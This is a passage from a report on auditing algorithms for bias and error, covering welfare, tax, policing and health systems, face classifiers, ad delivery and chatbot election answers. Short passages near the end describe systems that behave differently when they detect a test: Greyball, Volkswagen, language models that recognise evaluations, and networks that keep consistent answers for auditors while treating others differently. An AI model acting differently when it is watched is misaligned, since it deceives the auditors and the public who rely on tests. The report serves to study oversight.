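| The IRS's actual methods | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Actual total underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the gap, even in the last two rows, which assume perfect knowledge of each return. Prediction errors therefore cannot be the main cause.

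Audits that target overclaimed credits find different mistakes from audits that target unpaid tax. People who overclaim credits have often listed a child who does not qualify, a mistake that was more common among Black claimants. The researchers suggest that marriage rates play a part, since the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help to support. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they look poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

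Public documents describe the IRS's main programme for auditing claimants as a search for people who are ineligible for credits. As with the hospital score that predicted spending, the choice of target produced a racial gap even though the model had no access to race. Unlike spending, wrongly paid credits are a legitimate target in their own right, and auditing for them is cheap. An audit of a return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants' returns. Targeting total underpaid tax would have found more money per audit, but the researchers estimate that it would have raised the cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold.

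The IRS showed members of the team how it selects returns, but under its policy they could not publish details that might help people avoid selection. The Treasury also reviewed the results for confidential information. Readers therefore have to infer the cause from the public documents and from how closely the simulated search for overclaimed credits matches the IRS's real choices. The close match makes the explanation convincing, although the researchers think the design of the IRS's prediction model may also have contributed.

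The team released a first version in January 2023. That May, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion. In September he promised that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits of people claiming this and similar credits.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tried to prevent such a gap before using its model. The city wanted software to choose which welfare applications its investigators should check, a job that caseworkers did by hand. Applicants under investigation may have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit, and investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of cases.

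In early 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent Amsterdam a public records request for its Smart Check model. The newsroom's article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the city complied immediately, whereas similar requests elsewhere had taken more than a year. The law may have required Amsterdam to disclose some of this, but the city went further. Data protection law barred it from sharing individual applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent them the totals.

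The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on past applications, which staff reinvestigated without consequences for the applicants. The original model's results depended heavily on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
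|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those flagged, share with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

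The city then retrained the model. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to Westerners. Among those who had done nothing wrong, it did the reverse. The difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, so the city moved to a live pilot.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), written with Lighthouse Reports, reports on the model's screening of nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

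The threshold for flagging people was probably part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. It is less clear why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports could not explain it even with the code and the totals.

The journalists found a bias that the city had missed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and the retraining had made this worse. The city told them it had never checked whether applicants had children.

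In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing, but admitted that the team could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to drop the experiment in March 2022, long before the pilot, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

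Applicants may not have gained from the decision. The city went back to its caseworkers, who had also shown bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's own tests.

The audit had weaknesses too. The city could have altered the totals, although the journalists saw no sign of this, and the figures mostly agreed with its internal reports. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. Whether an application "deserved" investigation was partly a matter of opinion, as the city acknowledged, so the ground truth was less reliable than the percentages make it look.

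### COMPAS and the dispute over error rates

US courts use COMPAS, a score made by the company Northpointe, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias* (ProPublica, 2016) tested the score without Northpointe's help. ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, then checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years.

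COMPAS's mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and help White ones. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of White people as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black people and 48% of White people as low risk.

Northpointe replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups. About 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the White defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes how the argument led to research proving that some popular definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The invented hospital earlier showed the same conflict, and one equation explains why it is general:

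FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of people with high scores who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If PPV is the same for two groups but *p* is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same. In ProPublica's data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Putting these figures and the others above into the equation gives false positive rates of about 45% and 23%, as ProPublica found.

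Zaccour and colleagues blame such disputes largely on auditors' lack of access. In this case that is only partly right.

 Northpointe and ProPublica largely agreed about the numbers and disagreed about which of them mattered, and no amount of access would have settled that.

ProPublica's journalists could show whom COMPAS's errors affected, but without access to the formula they could not show which questionnaire answers produced them. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. None is about race, but some cover related matters, such as whether a parent ever went to prison. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment, but kept the calculation secret.

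ProPublica assembled the data itself and made a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that it had kept some reoffenders whom its two-year cutoff should have excluded, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, so the main finding still held. More seriously, the records show arrests and charges rather than crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the outcomes used to check the algorithm's predictions are biased.

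### Two Dutch benefit systems

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model much like Amsterdam's, built with the consultancy Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data under freedom-of-information law. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, reports that city officials sent the journalists key information by accident, and that most municipalities disclose less.

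Because the journalists had the model itself, they could see how each input affected the score, which ProPublica could not do. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, marital status and caseworkers' subjective impressions. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The city admitted that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

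Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published, though some later accounts credit them with forcing the suspension. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city paused it after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results.

Over six years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and drove many into debt. An algorithm had helped choose whom to check. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

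In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints, examined the case using tables of how the authority had treated parents of Dutch and foreign origin. The tables showed that the authority had checked parents of foreign origin more often. Tables like these can establish a gap, but many causes could produce the same gap. The Dutch data protection authority, which has powers to investigate, had already found in 2020 that part of the cause was a risk model that used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor.

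### nH Predict

Outsiders know much less about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, developed it. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients' families accused the company of using the predictions to cut off payment while patients still needed care. They alleged that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage.

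That figure does not give the error rate for patients who didn't appeal, because very few appeal and those who do may have the strongest cases. In October 2024 a Senate subcommittee, using documents obtained from insurers, reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with the families' account, but the company changed other procedures in the same period. Testing the tool itself would require each patient's predicted length of stay, the date payment stopped and what happened to the patient afterwards.

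### What consent changed

Auditors found similar harms at organisations that cooperated willingly and at those that did not. Both groups had systems that unfairly burdened women, migrants or Black people, and auditors could detect this because they had records of how the systems had treated real people.

The deployer's consent also mattered less than one might expect for explaining the cause of a problem. The journalists could inspect Rotterdam's model because they had a copy, and the data protection authority could inspect the childcare system because it had legal powers. ProPublica and the families suing UnitedHealth had neither a copy nor such powers. Amsterdam cooperated fully, but the change in its model's bias remained unexplained.

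The deployer's cooperation made the most difference when auditors wanted to test alternatives to an algorithm. The tax researchers could compare several prediction targets because the IRS gave them data from its random audits, which no outsider could have collected. Amsterdam could retrain its model, try it on new applicants and show that the correction had failed. ProPublica had outcomes for the defendants it studied, but it could not test a changed version of COMPAS without Northpointe's formula.

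Audit findings do not always lead to action. The IRS promised changes and Amsterdam stopped its pilot, but Northpointe defended its score. The authorities did not willingly expose the childcare scandal, yet it brought down a government. Public pressure can evidently force a response without the deployer's cooperation, at least when the harm is that large.

### Whether willing organisations have less to hide

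Organisations choose whether to cooperate, which may bias a comparison of the two groups. Those that agree to an audit may have the least to hide, in which case cooperative audits will make algorithms in general look better than they are.

There is some evidence for this. Wilson and colleagues attribute the success of their audit partly to the fact that pymetrics had already adopted and documented practices that outsiders could check. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that Amsterdam was forthcoming because it had gone to great lengths to build a fair system and was confident that it had succeeded. Rotterdam had not tested its system for bias, and France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias either.

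An organisation may agree to an audit because it expects a good result, but it can be wrong about its system, as Amsterdam was about its model. Many organisations do not know how their systems treat different groups. The IRS could not easily have known the size of its racial gap, because it did not record race. The hospitals that opened their files to researchers also got unfavourable results, although these were probably easier to accept when another company had built the score.

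Willingness to cooperate can also depend on politics. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on racial equity in January 2025, and the IRS may be less willing to work with future researchers.

The objection therefore weakens good results more than bad ones. Pymetrics passing its audit is little evidence about hiring firms that refuse to be examined. Amsterdam failed even though it spent years on its model and had every reason to want a fair one, which is a worrying sign for cities that took less care.

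Selection affects the other group too, because journalists pick systems they already suspect and may never publish an investigation that finds nothing wrong. Nobody can estimate how common these harms are from only seven cases chosen in such different ways. Companies can also keep unwelcome results private unless the contract prevents it, as the one with pymetrics did, so some organisations that agreed to an audit may have received bad results and never published them.

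## Tests run from outside without the deployer's consent

An auditor without the company's records or permission can still query the public parts of a system and look for patterns in the answers. The company does not control the inputs or the published results, though some companies have threatened testers with legal action.

### Building the test

The oldest design is the matched test used in the résumé experiments. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2024), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, describe a US experiment from the early 1970s in which pairs of people posing as couples, all telling the same story about themselves, visited 25 apartment houses with flats to rent. White pairs were told 80% of the time that a flat was available, and minority pairs less than half the time.

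When testing software, the auditor can change a name, a photograph or a postcode and keep the rest of the input the same. But it is hard to find a signal that conveys the trait being tested and little else. A first name may suggest someone's race and also their age or class, and the system may be reacting to those.

If a system remembers its users, the auditor needs test accounts. Two accounts that differ only in sex may see different pages for reasons unrelated to sex, such as an experiment the site is running or one account loading the page a minute later. Auditors can measure this noise by running two identical accounts side by side. If the identical accounts differ on 10% of what they see, a 12% difference between a man's account and a woman's is little evidence that the system treats them differently. Auditors also control only some of the system's inputs. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and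 Tredan, 2026) points out that YouTube's recommender uses thousands of input features, of which test accounts can vary only a few.

Scraping works well for studying what a system shows over time. An auditor who scrapes every day can later search the saved copies for something nobody had thought of at the start.

Volunteers can provide the experience of real people with real histories, which invented accounts lack. For a 2021 study by the non-profit Mozilla, more than 37,000 volunteers installed a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos they reported. But people who install such a tool are probably not typical viewers.

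### How many tests are enough

Suppose an auditor suspects that a job site passes on 10% of men's applications to employers and 7% of women's. The two rates will differ a little in any sample by chance, so the auditor has to set two standards. With 5% significance, a test of a site that treats everyone alike will wrongly report a gap one time in twenty. With 80% power, a test of a site that really has the three-point gap will detect it four times in five. The number of applications needed in each group is roughly

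*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. Rates of 10% and 7% give 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0651) / 0.0009, or about 1,350 per group. Smaller gaps require much larger samples, so the auditor would need about 5,850 per group to tell 10% from 8.5%.

Query limits can make a test this large take weeks. If the site accepts 20 applications a day from each account and the auditor runs five accounts, 2,700 applications take 27 days, and the company may update its model in the meantime. An auditor who stops at 300 applications per group has only about a 26% chance of detecting the real three-point gap. With that sample size, the observed gap must reach about 4.5 points to be statistically significant, so an auditor who does detect the gap will overstate it by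 half or more.

If the site openly blocks some of the tests at random, the auditor can send more. Silent blocking is worse because the auditor hears nothing and may count the blocked tests as rejections. If a spam filter discards 30% of all the test applications and the auditor makes this mistake, the measured rates fall to 7% and 4.9%, and the auditor then needs nearly 2,000 applications per group.

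Suppose applications from men and women have the same 10% success rate on a site, but the filter discards 30% of the women's applications and none of the men's, perhaps because the auditor created the women's accounts last and from a single network address. The auditor will measure a success rate of 10% for men and 7% for women, which looks like sex discrimination even though the site does not discriminate by sex.

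### Names and arrest advertisements

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, began with a few searches. A Google search for her own name, "Latanya Sweeney", brought up an advertisement that suggested an arrest. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records, and its database contained no arrest record for her. Searches for three women named Jill brought up neutral advertisements from the same company, although it held arrest records under all three names.

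To test whether this was a pattern, she took 63 first names, nearly all from two earlier studies of names given mostly to Black or mostly to White babies. She also needed surnames, because Google had explained that the advertisements matched a person's exact full name. She found real people by searching for phrases such as "Ebony PhD" and looking through social media. She used photographs, where she could find them, to check that the first names indicated race, which they did for 88% of the Black names and 96% of the White ones.

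She then searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google ads. Names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine drew ads suggesting an arrest in 81% to 86% of searches on one site and 92% to 95% on the other. For names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the figures were 23% to 29% on the first site and 0% to 60% on the second.

These names make the gap look larger than it was overall. Across all the names, a Black name was 25% more likely than a White one to get an ad suggesting an arrest on the site that carried more of the ads. One exception was Dustin, a name given mostly to White babies, which drew the arrest wording in 81% of searches on one site and every time on the other.

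Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first names. Google told the BBC that it did not engage in racial profiling and that advertisers chose the keywords.

Both statements could be true. Google's system favoured ads that people clicked on. If an advertiser supplies the same two versions of its text for every name, and people who search for Black names click the "arrested" version more often, the system will learn to show them that version. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) mentions this possibility alongside deliberate targeting. Sweeney's test could not distinguish between the two; to do that, an auditor would need the advertiser's instructions and Google's record of clicks. Researchers later had the same problem with ad delivery on Facebook.

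### Faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its program as Face++.

The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They labelled each person's sex and used a dermatological scale to classify skin tone as darker or lighter. The programs were right between 88% and 94% of the time overall, but they were much less accurate for some groups.

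Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, adding programs from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The table gives the error rates.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
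| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, far fewer than the 1,350 per group in the job-site example, but a few dozen faces per group are enough to reveal a gap of 34 points.

The researchers sent the companies their results before publication. Microsoft said it was working to improve its program, IBM announced a new version, and Megvii did not reply. All three companies' programs improved a great deal within about a year, while those of Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not included, still made many errors on darker-skinned women. This suggests that public exposure helped, although nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. The second test also reused the same faces, so some of the improvement may be limited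 to similar pictures.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, compared with 17% in the follow-up. Raji and Buolamwini attributed the difference to IBM counting only the guesses its program made with at least 99% confidence. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its product, and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. The second objection is partly fair, because the results don't show how often Amazon's program would confuse one person with another, which a police force would want to know.

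### Chatbots and elections

Outside testers often question chatbots about elections, since anyone can ask the questions and look up the answers. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One of the answers from Meta's Llama 2 was that Californians could vote by text message. PBS reported that Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong.

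For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), a team led by Sarah Cen put thousands of questions to a dozen models on most days from July to November 2024, collecting about 16 million responses. Some questions were about which traits suited which candidate. When Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated him less with almost every adjective except "incompetent", and several adjectives, including "charismatic" and "compassionate", shifted from him to her. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers cautioned that news events had not necessarily caused these shifts.

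Several groups then tested chatbots before the November 2026 midterms. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the non-profit States United, examined nearly 1,000 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI answers from the preceding autumn and winter. It reported that accuracy had improved, but that the answers directed voters to their state's official election website less than half of the time. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a test in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on elections and other news to four chatbots.

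In June, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit, collected 2,400 answers from six models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). They first wrote full, correct answers from official sources. They then asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary questions in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 such questions per model, chance alone could shift a score by up to about eight points either way, so the order of the bottom four means little. The models did better on the leading questions, and none endorsed the false or misleading claims in them more than 4% of the time.

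The test that drew the sharpest reply came from another non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that a consultancy collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven chatbots and AI search tools. Its questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

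The error rates in these tests look inconsistent until one checks what each counted as a failure.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, as reported by Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error, on any election question | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
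| Gardner, voting logistics | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Gardner, voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The two groups that counted wrong or outdated answers about voting got similar results. Some of the similarity may be chance, because they used different questions and chatbots, and de la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states whose rules were changing or in dispute.

Anthropic disputed the result for its chatbot, Claude. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The testers replied that they had got comparable results from the website. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

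Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists two protections on the Claude.ai website: standing instructions on political neutrality, and a banner that sends people with voting questions to a non-partisan information service. The June test also accessed five of its six models through developer interfaces, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that answers obtained this way may differ from what a voter would see. Meta made a similar complaint about the 2024 test.

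But neither protection would obviously correct a wrong date, though a banner may usefully stop a voter from relying on it. If the testers did get comparable results on the website, the interface cannot explain most of Claude's errors. Either side could settle this by asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day and publishing all the answers. The developer interface also matters in its own right because other companies build products on it.

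The daily collection also had a use that nobody had planned. On 20 October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented most of its survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the testers searched the answers they had already saved and found Wedgewood's figures in 869 of them, across 15 races. Because the chatbots cite their sources, the testers could also see where the figures had come from. Most of the answers cited websites that collect polls from many firms, and none cited Wedgewood's own website.

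### What outside tests find well

Outside tests work best when the harm is visible in the output. An advertisement that links a Black person's name to an arrest is objectionable regardless of what happens next, so Sweeney could show unequal treatment without any records.

Outside tests can also reveal failures on groups that a company did not test, or tested without disclosing the results. The tests before the midterms found such failures in Spanish. In June, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. In Gardner's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Eticas found a similar omission when it examined facial recognition in insurance. Researchers had repeatedly shown that the technology worked less well for women and people of colour, but had not tested it on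 people whose disabilities affect their appearance.

An outsider can also check a company's public claims against its product's behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its models responded appropriately to at least 99.8% of 600 election-related requests, and searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. It concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". The first test checked whether Claude refused harmful tasks and helped with legitimate ones, and the second checked whether it searched, but neither measured whether voters got the right answer. One of the two models, Sonnet 4.6, also took part in the June test with web search switched on, and only 64% of its English answers were accurate and complete. These figures can all be correct, because a model can search the web and still give an outdated deadline.

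### What outside tests miss

An outside test normally ends when the system responds, so it does not show what happens afterward. Sweeney could not see whether an employer had turned somebody down after reading one of the advertisements. The election testers know how often chatbots gave wrong deadlines, but not whether anyone missed a deadline as a result. The problem is more serious for risk scores, because nobody can check them without knowing the outcomes.

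Outsiders also cannot see who is exposed. Gardner's 13.9% is a share of test answers, and the number of voters who got a wrong answer depends on which chatbots they used. Suppose nine in ten voters put their question to ChatGPT, which is wrong one time in ten, and the rest ask Claude, which is wrong one time in three. The simple average of the two error rates is 22%, but only 12% of these voters get a wrong answer.

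Companies have data on how people actually use their systems. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but in judicial races and on ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Gardner's test covered only races for Congress and governor, so it missed the contests where people were most likely to ask for that help. Users also ask follow-up questions and have saved histories, while the June testers asked each question once, in a new conversation.

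Causes are also hard to establish. A matched test can show that changing a name changed the advertisement, but Sweeney's could not show whether the advertiser, Google or the people clicking were responsible. The Wedgewood case was easier because the chatbots printed their sources. Cen's team had no such evidence to explain shifts in the models' answers about the candidates' traits, which might have come from the news, an update by the developer or something else that changed in the same week.

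Some systems have no public interface. Urman and colleagues cite the algorithms that Britain, Canada and New Zealand use in immigration decisions such as visa requests. They conclude that nobody can audit these systems for bias without the governments' data, because researchers cannot submit large numbers of invented visa applications. They suspect this is why outsiders mostly study online platforms, even though discrimination in policing or hiring does at least as much harm.

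Auditors who cannot get a system's data can sometimes use other sources. Eticas audited VioGén, the system Spanish police use to estimate the danger to victims of gender-based violence, without access to its database. It used a public record of homicide victims and, through a support organisation, reached women who had suffered such violence. But a record of deaths leaves out women whose partners injured but did not kill them, and an auditor would also need their cases to find out how often the system underestimates danger.

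A system may behave differently when it detects a test. In 2017 the New York Times reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who posed as passengers to catch it operating without permission. One clue was a payment card linked to a police credit union. Uber then showed those officials a version of its app with cars that did not exist. A deployer could treat an auditor's test accounts the same way, and the auditor might never find out. Language models can also detect some tests, which is a particular worry when testing for dangerous capabilities.

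A company that doesn't detect the auditor could still change its system after the test. Le Merrer and Tredan discuss a possible defence, choosing questions whose answers limit what the company can later change. If a lender approves everyone above a single income threshold between 0 and 100,000 dollars, an auditor can find the threshold to within 100 dollars in about ten queries by halving the range each time. The lender then can't move the threshold much without contradicting an earlier answer. But this works only if the auditor knows what kind of rule the lender uses. It also fails for large neural networks, which are flexible enough to repeat every answer they gave the auditor while treating everyone else differently.

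Testing in secret can also help the auditor, because a system may behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test, and the cars passed official inspections for years. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this in 2014 by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

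## Systems examined both from outside and with the company's help

Few systems have been audited both from outside and with the company's help, so the two approaches are hard to compare directly. The best-documented case is Facebook's ad delivery. The nearest other cases are Facebook's news feed during the 2020 US election and Twitter's automatic photo cropping.

### Facebook's choice of who sees an advertisement

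An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook decides which people in that audience see the ad. Facebook holds an automated auction for each ad space on a user's page and favours ads that it expects the user to respond to. As a result, an advertiser who excludes nobody may still reach mostly men.

In March 2019 the US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination, partly over how its system delivered ads. Facebook said the department had no evidence that the delivery system discriminated. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) provided such evidence within a week. The researchers had no special access and spent more than $8,500 on ads as ordinary customers. They ran the ads in groups with the same audience, budget and schedule. Neither the advertiser's targeting nor competition from other advertisers could explain a difference in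 who saw the ads within a group, because both were the same for every ad.

The budgets had to match because budget also affects who sees an ad. When the researchers ran identical ads on different budgets, the audience was more than 55% men at the lowest budget and less than 45% men at the highest, probably because advertisers compete harder to reach women.

Facebook reports the sex and location of the people an ad reaches, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They uploaded the details of White voters from one part of the state and Black voters from another, so that a viewer's location indicated race. For the housing ads, they also swapped the regions and ran the test again, in case people in the two places wanted different homes.

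The job ads covered 11 kinds of work and linked to real listings. At the extremes, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The Black share of the audience for housing ads ranged from 51% to 72%, depending on the property.

Sweeney could not tell whether Google's system or the people clicking had caused the pattern in her arrest advertisements. Ali and colleagues separated these two possible causes in a study of Facebook. They took pictures likely to appeal mostly to men or mostly to women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the picture. When the researchers offered these ads to all US users, the "male" pictures reached audiences that were about 58% men, and the "female" ones about 44%. Viewers' reactions could not have caused the gap,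 since everyone saw the same blank square. Facebook's software had almost certainly analysed the pictures and predicted who would like them.

The researchers acknowledge that these results cover only their own ads. Facebook could also have argued that more men than women are qualified for lumber work, and US law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, dealt with this objection by advertising pairs of similar jobs at companies with different workforces. Delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart need much the same skills, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If a platform considers only qualifications, the two ads should reach the same mix of people. The researchers also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia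 and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn.

On Facebook, the ads reproduced the difference between the workforces in all nine trials. On LinkedIn, only one trial showed a significant gap, which could be due to chance, since nine tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time.

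LinkedIn's good result is weaker than it looks, however, because the samples were small. In one trial, women accounted for 233 of the 474 views of the Domino's ad whose viewers' sex the researchers could infer (49.2%), and 232 of 426 for Instacart (54.5%). The test they used is

Z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *p* is the share in both samples combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. Ignoring the sign, this gives 1.59, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance. With samples of this size, the gap would have to reach about 6.5 points to count, so the test could easily miss a real gap of five.

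The researchers also tested whether the skew could be attributed to the advertiser's choice of goal. They had first asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the skew shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three trials for each type of job.

### The settlement and the reviewer

The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022 and settled the case at the same time. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed, and to change how it delivers housing ads.

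Meta calls the change the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see a housing ad with those who could have seen it. Suppose that men account for half of all recent ad views among the people an advertiser has targeted, but only 40% of the views of one particular ad. The variance is then

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

which means that 10% of the views would have to move from women to men to restore the balance. Meta makes the same calculation for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes, much as the tax researchers did.

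Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system corrects an imbalance. Ads compete in the auction on

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

where the estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The system raises or lowers the bid for different users to shift the ad towards the group that is seeing too little of it.

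The settlement required an independent reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the consultancy Guidehouse, with the department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse checked the share of housing ads with a variance of 10% or less and the share with a variance of 5% or less. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covered January to April 2024, and its October 2024 report covered the next four months. These are the figures for ads with at least 300 views.

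| Measure | Target | January to April 2024 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
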